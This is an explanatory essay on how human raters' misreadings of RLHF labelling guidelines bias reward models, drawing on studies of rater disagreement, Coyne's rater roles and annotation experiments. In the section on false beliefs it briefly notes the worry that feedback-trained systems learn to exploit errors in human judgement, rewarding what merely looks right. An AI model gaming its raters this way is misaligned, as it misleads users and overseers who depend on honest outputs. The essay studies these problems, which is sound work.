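# When a Rater Misreads the Guidelines: What Should a Learning System Infer?

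## What goes wrong when a rater misreads the guidelines?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it for qualities that people recognise easily but struggle to define, such as whether an answer is helpful or a summary is good. It became famous with ChatGPT and is now one of several stages in building a language model. AI judges now do some of the work, but professional workforces still produce comparison data for the most popular models, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

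Raters, the people who make the comparisons, are also called annotators, labellers or evaluators in the literature. They usually work from written guidelines rather than only reporting their tastes, and some of them misunderstand the guidelines. A rater who does so will make the same mistake repeatedly, which biases the labels in one direction, and a system that learns from those labels will tend to pick up the same bias.

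### How ratings become behaviour

The process starts with the guidelines, which Lambert describes as intricate documents, full of corner cases and priorities, agreed between the company buying the data and the vendor supplying it. They can also be short. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), raters judged summaries of Reddit posts using a few lines of written instructions: a good summary is useful, states the important points accurately and makes sense on its own, and a bad one includes information that isn't in the post. The raters also saw example comparisons that the researchers had labelled.

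Next, raters label the data. A rater typically sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Developers prefer comparisons to marks out of ten because people find it hard to give consistent numerical scores. If several raters have judged the same pair, the developers may combine their votes, for instance by majority. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) counts this as a separate step.

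The third step turns the labels into a scoring rule. Developers train a reward model, usually a modified language model, to give each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a number *r(x, y)*. For every labelled pair, training reduces the quantity

−log σ( *r*(*x*, chosen answer) − *r*(*x*, rejected answer) ), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*).

The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one and large when the order is reversed, so training on each label raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. After training on thousands of pairs, the model can score answers that no rater has seen.

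In the last step, the system being trained writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty usually keeps the system from drifting too far from where it started. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and train the system directly on the labels, but they depend on the raters in much the same way.

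In this basic recipe, the text of the guidelines plays no part after the labelling. The reward model receives prompts, answers and choices, so the intended meaning of the guidelines reaches the system only through what the raters understood.

The summarisation project of Ziegler and colleagues is an early example of a system learning something its designers didn't intend from raters' labels. The system copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles, yet raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of cases, respectively. The researchers had wanted something better than copying. They suspected that some raters were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy, and they concluded that the raters had evaluated something other than "the notion of quality we wanted our model to learn". When picking the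 best of four Reddit summaries, two of the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time. A researcher and a rater agreed far less often (the paper gives 38% in one place and 46% in another; random picking would give 25%). This wasn't a clean case of misreading, since the instructions never mentioned copying, but the system was still trained on labels that didn't match the researchers' intentions.

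A year later an overlapping team at OpenAI tried again. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave raters detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and sent them regular feedback. Raters agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, while researchers agreed with one another on 73%. This close supervision seems to have removed most of the gap between raters and researchers, at least on one fairly narrow task with a team willing to provide it.

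### Working backwards from choices

Long before chatbots, researchers studied a closely related problem called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward, while IRL uses someone's behaviour to infer what they were trying to achieve. An early paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the task as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". For example, a learner that watches a driver slow down near schools might infer that the driver cares about children's safety.

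Specialists differ on whether RLHF is a form of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, separate the two because people demonstrate a task in IRL, whereas in RLHF they judge someone else's attempt. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, count RLHF as IRL because both infer an underlying objective from what people do. The second view is more useful here because, as Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) argue in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, a demonstration and a comparison are both choices. The demonstrator picks one course of action out of all the possible ones, the rater picks one answer out of two, and in each case the learner looks for a reward that would make the choice sensible.

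Hardly anyone now assumes that people choose optimally. The usual substitute is a noise model called Boltzmann rationality, in which people choose better options exponentially more often than worse ones. This model allows for mistakes but still assumes that the person is aiming at the right thing. It therefore doesn't account for a rater who has misread the guidelines, who may be careful, consistent and skilled but is aiming at something else.

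### A guideline about length

Suppose the guidelines include the rule "if both answers are correct, prefer the shorter". Most raters take it as written, but some take it to mean "prefer the fuller answer", perhaps because an earlier job had a rule like that. Every rater, however they understand the rule, also picks the answer they didn't intend on 20% of items.

The numbers are invented but plausible. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites earlier work in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Length is also a realistic subject. Lambert lists verbosity among the known biases of preference data, and Stiennon and colleagues found that differences in length explained about a third of the advantage that human feedback gave their larger model over ordinary supervised training.

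If a quarter of 100 labels on pairs where both answers are correct come from raters who have misread the rule, and all raters slip one time in five, the misreaders pick the longer answer 20 times and the shorter one 5 times. The other raters pick the shorter answer 60 times and the longer one 15 times. The longer answer therefore wins 35 times, 20 through misreading and 15 through carelessness, and no single label shows which kind of error produced it. Five of the labels that look right are also accidents, made by raters who meant to pick the longer answer.

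Collecting more labels corrects for slips but not for misreadings. If five raters label each pair, and each is right 80% of the time and slips independently, the majority is right about 94% of the time. But a rater who has misread the guidelines will get about 800 of the next thousand labels wrong. If half the raters share the misreading, the pooled labels split evenly and no longer show a preference for shorter answers. If more than half share it, the labels favour longer answers.

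### Five reasons for a surprising label

A rater can give an unexpected label for reasons other than a slip or a misreading. Suppose a prompt asks at what temperature water boils. One answer is "212 °F". The other says that water boils at 100 °C at sea level and at about one degree less for every 300 metres of altitude. Both are correct and the rule favours the first, but a rater picks the second.

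The rater may have meant to choose the short answer but clicked on the wrong one. A learning system with this information would give the label little or no weight and rely on other labels for similar pairs. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) describes random errors of this kind as adding variability without consistently pushing the labels in any direction.

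The rater may instead have misread the rule and believe that it asks for the fuller answer. The label then carries plenty of information about the rater's version of the rule. The ideal learner would work out that version and reinterpret the rater's other labels accordingly, which for this rule means reversing them. It would also let someone know, so that they could correct the rater. The same guide warns that systematic error can distort results even when agreement between raters is high. This can happen because people who share a misunderstanding agree with each other.

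A third possibility is that the rater understands the guidelines but has a false belief about the output. A rater who grew up with Celsius may not recognise 212 °F as the boiling point of water and may mark the short answer down as wrong. The learner should keep the rater's preference for correct answers but correct the mistaken belief. Taking the label at face value is particularly dangerous here because it rewards whatever looks right to someone who is mistaken. Kaufmann and colleagues mention the worry that systems trained on human feedback may learn to exploit errors in human judgement.

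The fault may also lie in the guideline. The rule doesn't settle whether "212 °F" counts as correct if it leaves out the effect of altitude, and two careful raters could fairly disagree. A learner shouldn't treat either of them as confused. It should stay uncertain about such cases and, where it can, refer the question to the people who wrote the guideline, who may never have thought about it. Researchers disagree on how to classify this cause. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) groups unclear guidelines with lapses of attention, as noise to clean up. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) groups an ambiguous codebook (the coding manual that annotators follow) with annotators' stable biases, as a systematic source of disagreement. The second grouping seems more accurate when one reading of the ambiguous text is more natural, since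 most raters will then favor that reading.

Finally, the rater may understand the rule and reject it. Someone who used to teach might think that a bare number helps nobody and choose the longer answer on principle. It would be wrong to file this under error. The ideal learner would record it as an objection and keep it separate from evidence about what the guidelines mean. Whether the objection should also change the system's behaviour depends on what authority raters have, and the learner can't read that off the labels. (Raters can depart from the guidelines on purpose for duller reasons as well. Xu and Jurgens note that some choose labels strategically to maximise their pay.)

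So the same click calls for five different responses, some of which conflict, and statistics alone can only partly separate the causes. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) splits the error in a label into three parts: the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of the person labelling it, and passing influences such as fatigue. It illustrates the split with two annotators who each judge the same claims twice. Someone who marks a claim true the first time and false the second has probably slipped. If both give the same wrong answer both times, the item is probably ambiguous. That roughly covers two of the five causes. The other three are all stable tendencies of the person. The paper's example is a false belief, held by an annotator without medical knowledge who twice marks a true claim about vitamin D as false. A misreading or a principled objection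 would look much the same in those data.

### Three things to learn from one label

What the learner should do also depends on its target, and there are at least three candidates. It could try to predict the label, meaning which answer raters will pick. It could try to learn what the rater wanted. Or it could try to learn the intended instruction, meaning what the guideline writers meant raters to do with this pair.

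When everyone understands the rule and pays attention, the three coincide and nobody needs to choose. They separate in the boiling-water case, depending on why the rater picked the longer answer:

| Cause | The label | What the rater wanted | What the authors intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Longer | Shorter | Shorter |
| Misreading | Longer | To follow the rule, and so the longer | Shorter |
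| False belief about the output | Longer | A correct answer; of two correct ones, the shorter | Shorter |
| Ambiguous guideline | Longer | Longer, on one fair reading | Nothing definite |
| Deliberate disagreement | Longer | Longer | Shorter |

Researchers usually train for the first target, often while hoping to reach the third. Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward model to predict which summary is better "as judged by our labelers", but they defined the task as producing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments", meaning the researchers'. They supervised the raters carefully to try to make the two sets of judgments match.

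The second target is hard to pin down. A rater who misreads the rule wants the longer answer to win, but only because they want to follow the instructions, which actually favor the shorter one. Some raters may have no settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up a preference on the spot or understand identical questions differently. Removing the most inconsistent raters from the study's data flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

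The third target doesn't always exist either. Guidelines usually have several authors, who can disagree about a particular pair, as the OpenAI researchers did, and who can't have foreseen every case. What they wrote can also differ from what they meant. When *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) asked people who had worked on annotation about errors, it defined an error as a label that doesn't match the stated guidelines. By that definition, a rater who follows a badly worded rule to the letter makes no error, even if the result is the opposite of what the rule's authors intended.

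A learner has the text of the guidelines, a set of answer pairs and a record of which rater chose which answer. It lacks the guideline authors' verdict on each pair, except perhaps on a few gold items, which are test items whose correct label the authors fixed in advance. Some raters consistently misread the guidelines, and the learner doesn't know which ones. When the labels favour the longer answer and the guidelines favour the shorter, which of the three targets should the reward follow? Can the learner tell from this information that misreading is the cause? If it can only make a good guess, may it act on that guess without asking anyone?

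## Whose judgement are the labels supposed to carry?

We can call a label mistaken only if we can say whose judgement it should have matched. This seems easy with the length rule, because the people who wrote the guidelines wanted shorter answers, and a rater who picks longer ones isn't giving them what they asked for. But developers don't always hire raters to repeat the developers' own views. They may want to learn something they don't know, or to hand over a decision they don't think they should make alone. In those cases, a surprising label is less obviously a mistake.

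Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters, which he calls extension, evidence and authority. He doesn't discuss raters who misread their guidelines, so the conclusions below about misreading go beyond his paper, and he might not accept them all.

### Three roles for a rater

In the extension role, raters stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every pair. They should answer as they think the designers would. Coyne says that designers have no reason not to overrule a rater who they believe got a case wrong. He also says that designers should choose raters who are likely to reproduce their judgements, and drop those who diverge too much.

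A rater who has the length rule backwards has failed at this job, but discarding their labels would waste information. If the misreading were known, a learner could reverse those labels on pairs where both answers are correct, and would recover the intended answer as often as it would from an equally careful rater who understood the rule. This is compatible with the extension role, since the rater's own opinion was never meant to count. Coyne also thinks that designers can treat disagreement between such raters as statistical noise. That works for slips, but not for a misreading that most of them share.

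In the evidence role, raters know or notice something that the designers don't, and it would be irrational for the designers to ignore them. The evidence may concern a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or what a community believes or prefers, such as whether people find a song lyric offensive.

Misreading damages these two kinds of evidence differently. Suppose the developer mainly wants to know which answers are correct, and uses the length rule to break ties. When a rater who understands the rule picks the longer answer, the developer can infer that the rater thought the shorter one was wrong. A misreader's choice of the longer answer shows only that the misreader thought it was right. That label is still useful if the learner takes into account how the rater understood the rule. Reversing all of the misreader's labels would be a mistake, because when only one answer is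 correct, the misreader picks the same one as everybody else.

Now suppose the developer wants to know what length people like, and asks raters to choose the answer they would rather receive. A rater who thinks the task is to pick the fuller answer will do so whatever length they prefer, so the label isn't evidence of their preference. Reversing the label would assume a preference for short answers that the rater may not have. The learner should set the label aside, and someone should ask the rater again.

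In the authority role, raters' labels count because the raters have a right to decide. Coyne thinks a group could have that right if its members were a random or representative sample of the public and the developer had agreed to be bound by their decisions. He doesn't think being hired is enough. He compares such a group to a "mini-legislature" and would use one for politically controversial questions, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer.

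The length rule doesn't fit this role, because a developer who tells raters to prefer shorter answers has made the decision instead of leaving it to them. Suppose instead that a representative panel votes on whether the system should give the shorter of two correct answers, and one member thinks "yes" means the longer one. Coyne says that a rater's view of harmfulness must at least be a reasonable view of harmfulness "and not something else", which suggests that a vote on a misunderstood question carries little authority. That doesn't entitle anyone else to cast the vote. If the designers reversed it, they would be replacing the member's decision with their own guess about it, even if the guess were good. They should explain the question and let the member vote again.

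### What two companies asked of their raters

Coyne's main example of extension is InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained the language model GPT-3 to follow users' instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They also screened candidate labelers partly by how often the candidates agreed with the researchers, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement.

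The passage he quotes is more mixed than his use of it suggests. It lists the raters' own preferences first, then the researchers', then those of OpenAI's customers, whose prompts shaped the data. For borderline cases, the guidelines for the final evaluations told raters to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which sounds more like a request for the rater's own opinion.

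The intended instruction also changed during the project. Raters were to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A rater who still applied the old priorities in the evaluations would have been misreading the guidelines, even though the same judgements had been right before.

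Anthropic took a looser approach. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". They chose workers for the quality of their writing and conversation and didn't filter them by agreement. When they checked later, workers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time. Coyne classes this as evidence, partly because the researchers hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd". The crowd was fairly small, since about 20 workers had produced some 80% of the data when the researchers made their selection. Coyne also faults the researchers for discussing hard cases with workers on Slack, which he thinks diluted the workers' independent judgement. Bai and colleagues describe the channel as a way to keep pay fair and hear about problems.

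A rater who rewarded length for its own sake would have been wrong under the guidelines for OpenAI's final evaluations, which counted "overly long or rambling answers" as unhelpful. The same rater at Anthropic would only have been expressing an opinion about helpfulness.

Anthropic's workers could still get things wrong. The researchers told them that "lying isn't helpful", so a worker who knowingly rewarded a pleasing lie was breaking an instruction. In one task, workers tried to provoke the model into misbehaving and then picked the more harmful of two responses. They used almost the same screen as in the ordinary task, where they picked the more helpful one. A worker who missed the difference would have produced reversed labels, no matter how much freedom they had to decide what "harmful" meant.

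### Why designers can't both overrule raters and defer to them

Coyne calls the combination of extension and authority "flatly inconsistent". Designers who want raters to extend the designers' own judgement will select people who agree with them, train them on worked examples and override them when they stray. Each of these practices makes raters less independent of the designers, and raters with authority need that independence. If a company recruited a representative panel and then removed everyone who disagreed with its staff on test questions, the remaining members would no longer represent the public. Coyne worries that companies could still present such a process as democratic and shift some of the responsibility for its results onto the raters.

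This makes misreadings awkward to catch. Gold items are an obvious way to find a rater who has a rule backwards, but Coyne says designers should avoid them when raters have authority. A developer could instead ask panel members to restate the question, or to explain what would happen if "yes" won. That would test their understanding without penalising them for their answers.

Other combinations are easier to defend. Designers may want whatever the community wants, in which case raters extend the designers' judgement by supplying evidence about the community. Evidence and authority can also go together, as in a jury. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are chosen at random.

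Designers can also give raters different roles for different questions, which is Coyne's main recommendation. He would usually treat style as extension and factual accuracy as evidence. The length rule involves both. A rater may know better than the designers whether the two answers are correct, but the designers have already made the stylistic choice to prefer the shorter one. They should listen to a chemist who picks the longer answer because the shorter one contains an error, but they can overrule a chemist who has misread "shorter". A single click doesn't show which of these happened. Asking raters only whether each answer is correct, and having a computer compare the lengths, would remove the problem.

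Many instructions leave raters to guess which role they have. Coyne calls the result fragmentation. Some raters try to predict what the company wants, others apply their own standards or those of their community, and the reward model learns from the mixture. He cites InstructGPT's instruction to make sure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless". That is a little unfair, because the guidelines define each word and give examples, but the definitions don't fully settle whose standards apply. The problem seems to be widespread. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) observes that many protocols don't fully specify how raters should judge responses, especially when the raters are experts, and leave the reward model to learn the criteria implicitly.

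A rater can therefore understand a rule and still misunderstand the job. Someone might know that the rule favours short answers but pick the longer one because they think the company is paying for their honest opinion. This looks like deliberate disagreement, but the rater would probably change the label if they learned that the company only wanted the rule applied.

### Prescriptive and descriptive labelling

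Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) draw a similar distinction for language datasets in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They call labelling prescriptive when raters are supposed to apply one belief, set out in the guidelines, and descriptive when raters are supposed to report their own beliefs. A social media company enforcing its hate speech policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying what different people find hateful needs descriptive ones.

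In prescriptive labelling, disagreement shows that raters have misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate, and the people running the project should address either problem. In descriptive labelling, disagreement may reflect a real difference of opinion, which the project set out to capture, or it may be an error. It's hard to tell which without a correct label to compare against.

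Röttger and colleagues tested the effect of instructions by having three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly.

| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
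| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The group with the short definition behaved much like the people who gave their personal feelings. Although asked about "criteria", they apparently still used their own judgement when the criteria were thin. This gives some support to Coyne's idea of fragmentation, for which he offers no experiment. The high agreement in the group with detailed guidelines is good evidence that its members applied the same standard, but weaker evidence that it was the intended one, since raters can agree on a misreading.

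Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, applied the distinction to the data used to train language models. They class Anthropic's helpfulness data as descriptive and OpenAI's summarisation work as prescriptive, and they say that disagreement in prescriptive projects represents misunderstanding of the guidelines, among other things. They also point out that Ziegler and colleagues take both positions on one page, calling the evaluation of a summary subjective but also discussing averaging away the "noise" in people's labels. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that RLHF is a hybrid of survey research and content moderation. Developers present it as a way to learn people's preferences, but they tell raters in advance how to interpret good behaviour and then filter out or merge their disagreements.

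Prescriptive labelling fits the extension role well. Descriptive labelling could serve either as evidence about people's preferences or as an exercise of authority, depending on what the developer has promised to do with the results. Switching to descriptive labels doesn't prevent misreading, because a rater asked what they personally find hateful may still answer with what they think others would.

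### When the guidelines don't settle the case

A rater can only misread an instruction if the instruction has a definite meaning. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) draws on hermeneutics, the philosophical study of interpretation, to argue that instructions often lack one in hard cases. A principle such as "avoid harm" is general, so before applying it someone has to decide which features of the case matter, how broadly to read the principle and how to weigh it against others. When principles conflict, or when none clearly applies, the list of principles doesn't settle these questions. Measurements of raters' discretion suggest that such cases are common in training data. The rater or the person who wrote the tie-breaking rule still has to settle each one, and the final label doesn't record how they did it.

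Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol an adult can safely take in a day. Two answers give the right limit, but the longer one adds a warning that many cold remedies also contain paracetamol. The length rule favours the shorter answer, while a guideline about preventing harm favours the longer one. If the people who wrote the guidelines never thought about this conflict, they had no intention that a rater could misread. They could give a ruling if asked, but they would probably be deciding on the spot. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* says that InstructGPT's researchers revised their instructions partly because they had "developed a better understanding of what we wanted to measure".

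Legal philosophers have argued about this for decades. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, cites H.L.A. Hart's view that people who make rules for the future suffer from ignorance of the facts and from "relative indeterminacy of aim". Hart thought that when rules and precedents run out, judges have to balance the competing interests themselves. Ronald Dworkin, another of Caputo's main sources, put more weight on the principles behind the law. A learner that followed Dworkin might still find a best answer to the paracetamol question, perhaps the one with the warning. But that answer would be the learner's own conclusion about what the guidelines ought to require, and calling it the authors' instruction would be misleading.

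None of this justifies reading "shorter" as "longer". If two answers are correct, one is twice as long and no other guideline applies, the rater has no competing considerations to weigh. Razeghi seems to agree. Where all the relevant principles favour the same answer and raters still disagree, he says it would be more natural to speak of "misreading or ignoring the text", and he denies that interpretation is unconstrained discretion. Kirk and colleagues likewise expect disputes more at the margins than at the extremes, and much less debate about an answer's length than about its harmlessness.

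The two kinds of disagreement should also look different in the data. Raters who differ only over how to resolve conflicts between guidelines will agree on easy pairs, while a rater who has the length rule backwards will get those wrong too. A learner can therefore aim for a definite answer on the easy pairs while staying uncertain about the paracetamol pair.

Some cases fall in between. InstructGPT's researchers told raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty. The trained model sometimes hedged even when a question had a fairly clear answer, which the researchers listed as a mistake. They suspected that raters had been rewarding hedged answers and that the reward model had learned to favor them too. If so, the raters may have taken the instruction too far, or the instruction may not have specified how much hedging was enough.

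## How often do raters misread guidelines, and why?

Nobody has published a good estimate of how often raters misread the guidelines when they label data for a leading AI company. Researchers have mostly measured how often raters disagree, which is easier because they can do it with two labels for the same item, without knowing the right answer. But raters also disagree for other reasons, and those who misread a guideline in the same way agree with each other. To measure misreading, researchers need to know the intended answer and be able to tell a misunderstanding from a careless mistake. Few studies meet the first condition, and hardly any meet both.

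### How much raters disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses individual raters' labels from two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose creators had released only the combined verdicts. Four people compared the answers in each of MultiPref's roughly 10,000 pairs, and three to five people scored the answers in each of HelpSteer2's 12,000 pairs. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better, excluding pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. Raters diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Each answer was strongly preferred by at least one rater in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

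To find out why, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then classified another 50 pairs from each. A pair could have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

| Apparent cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request was underspecified | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
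| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals over safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals over what the model can do | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste, not raters' mistakes. They may be right, but their method couldn't easily have shown otherwise. They inferred the causes from the prompts and answers without asking the raters, and none of their categories covers a misread guideline. If the length rule had applied to these pairs, a rater who had it backwards would have disagreed with the others over long answers. That would have looked like a difference of taste about length, which is already the most common cause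 in the table.

A smaller study, *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025), did allow for plain mistakes when it re-examined part of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In one conversation, a user says that board games are a great idea for a date and asks for other suggestions. The original rater chose an answer that only offered more about board games over one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking together. The researchers call this mislabelling, which seems right, but we can't tell from the label alone whether the rater clicked on the wrong answer, skimmed the conversation or misunderstood the job.

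However, where the study's own annotators had trouble agreeing, Yeh and colleagues attributed most of the disagreement to causes other than clear mistakes: 28% to the subjectivity of the question, 29% to different criteria and 37% to different thresholds. With different criteria, one person might prefer a direct answer and another a follow-up question. With different thresholds, both people notice the same flaw but disagree about how serious it is. Since Anthropic had largely let its workers decide what "helpful" meant, most of this disagreement counts as opinion. In a project with strict guidelines, the same patterns could be evidence of misreading, because the guidelines are supposed to settle both the criteria and the thresholds.

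Some labels are weak evidence of what the rater understood. Anthropic's workers could not record that both answers were bad, so when both gave harmful advice or ignored the question, the workers had to pick one on some other basis.

### Labels that go against written principles

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) compared raters' labels in two safety datasets, Anthropic's harmlessness data and PKU-SafeRLHF, with 21 principles, such as rejecting cruelty and being helpful. For each pair of answers, they had the language model GPT-4o judge which answer each principle favoured, if either. They then sorted the pairs by whether the principles agreed, conflicted or all favoured neither answer. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs, and in those cases somebody has to decide which principle takes priority. The researchers call this latitude "discretion",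 by analogy with judges.

When the principles agreed, raters should have had nothing left to decide, but their labels still contradicted the principles 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the rate was 14.4% for overall preferences, 20.0% for helpfulness and 14.0% for safety. Buyl and colleagues describe these labels as arbitrary.

The raters had never seen the 21 principles, so the 28.9% figure is not a rate of misreading. The researchers borrowed the list from another project and applied it to existing labels. Their definition of agreement is also weak, requiring only one principle in favour of an answer and none against. The result also depends on GPT-4o's judgement. GPT-4o's own overall preferences went against the principles less than 1% of the time on Anthropic's data, compared with 9.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15.6% for DeepSeek-V3. The other two models presumably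 understood the question, so some of the gap between humans and principles probably comes from how GPT-4o applies the principles.

That 28.9% may well include real misreadings, such as reversed labels from workers who missed the switch between Anthropic's two tasks. But the study can't separate misreadings from considered opinions.

### When researchers know the intended answer

*In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) comes closer to measuring misreading, because the researchers decided beforehand what each instruction meant. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to answer one of three questions about dog pictures from a set of 40. Each question had two possible meanings. For example, a "toy dog" may be a children's toy or a Chihuahua, since "toy" is also a name for small breeds.

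Some workers saw only the question. Others also saw randomly chosen examples with the correct answers, or short rulings on unclear cases, such as a note that inanimate objects don't count. Nine workers labelled each image in each version of the task. The table gives the share of correct labels.

| Question | What the researchers meant | Question only | Random examples | Rulings on unclear cases |
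|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a dog? | Dogs of any size | 75.6% | 83.0% | 91.0% |
| Is there a dog? | Dogs and similar animals, such as wolves | 70.1% | 66.4% | 91.0% |
| Is there a fake dog? | Animals that resemble dogs | 47.8% | 59.0% | 79.0% |
| Is there a fake dog? | Cartoons, toys, robots, statues and the like | 78.7% | 85.5% | 87.0% |
| Is there a toy dog? | Small breeds | 69.1% | 78.7% | 91.0% |
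| Is there a toy dog? | Children's toys | 92.9% | 96.0% | 96.9% |

Workers who saw only the question were given the same wording whichever meaning of "fake dog" the researchers had in mind. Their labels were correct 79% of the time when it meant a statue or a cartoon, but slightly less than half the time when it meant a wolf or a fox.

It seems harsh to say that these workers misread the instruction, since "fake dog" is an odd way to ask for a wolf and the fault lies mainly with the instruction. But a system trained on their labels would still learn something other than what the researchers wanted, and more labels wouldn't have helped much. With random examples in the instructions, the majority vote of nine workers was wrong on most of the ambiguous images in two of the six tasks, the ones where wolves and similar animals counted as dogs or as fake dogs. In those same tasks, workers were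 right about 99% and 87% of the time on the unambiguous images, so a developer who tested them only on those images would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

The rulings came from a procedure called FIND-RESOLVE-LABEL. First, workers search the internet for images that the instructions leave unclear and give each one a short name, such as "toy dog". The person who wrote the instructions then decides how to label some of those cases. Finally, other workers label the data, with those decisions added to their instructions.

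On the hardest task, accuracy rose from 48% with the question alone to 79% with the named rulings and 82% when the workers also saw the images. In all six tasks, the names alone helped more than the images alone. Workers also applied the rulings to related cases. After learning that a robot dog didn't count as a dog, they correctly excluded stuffed toys, which no ruling covered.

Random examples were less reliable and sometimes reduced accuracy. When the researchers wanted wolves and foxes to count as dogs, workers labelled such animals correctly 37% of the time with no examples, 15% with random ones and 74% with the named rulings. These figures come from only a few images, but examples that leave out the surprising case could plausibly make people more confident in the ordinary reading.

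About a fifth of the labels on the hardest task were still wrong after the rulings. Some workers may have missed or misunderstood the rulings, which would be misreading in the full sense. Others may not have been able to tell a fox from a dog, and the researchers suspect that such ignorance caused some of the errors. The accuracy figures don't show how many errors came from each cause.

In the same project, Pradhan and colleagues also measured misunderstanding more directly. In pilot runs of the search stage, workers were supposed to find images that might or might not contain a dog, but some sent in general pictures of the sort that come up in a search for "ambiguous image". The researchers clarified their instructions, then compared two groups of 15 workers and judged whether each person seemed to have understood the task and found a plausible example. Nine of the 15 workers who saw only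 a single example from the researchers seemed to have done so, compared with 14 of the 15 who could also see what earlier workers had found.

These samples are tiny, and they depend on the researchers recognising a misunderstanding, which isn't guaranteed. One worker submitted a photograph of a man, which the researchers took for spam until they realised that he was a television personality known as Dog the Bounty Hunter. Another sent a Chihuahua with the label "toy dog", using a meaning of the phrase that the researchers had to look up.

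### Do clearer guidelines solve the problem?

In the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, people given detailed guidelines agreed with each other far more than people given a short definition. *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues, 2024), a study of Meta's Llama 2 language models, offers weaker evidence of the same pattern. It sorted more than 21,000 outputs into six categories, including answers, partial answers, refusals and harmful refusals. A refusal counted as harmful if it relied on a damaging association. For example, a model declined to complete a sentence about Mohammed boarding a plane because the sentence might refer to violence.

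Two people labelled each output, and they wrote their guidelines partway through the work. On one model's outputs, they disagreed about 8% of the time before writing the guidelines and about 3% afterwards. The comparison wasn't randomised, and the annotators had also had more practice by then. They were the paper's own authors, so they knew what the guidelines were supposed to mean. Hired raters reading someone else's guidelines might not improve as much.

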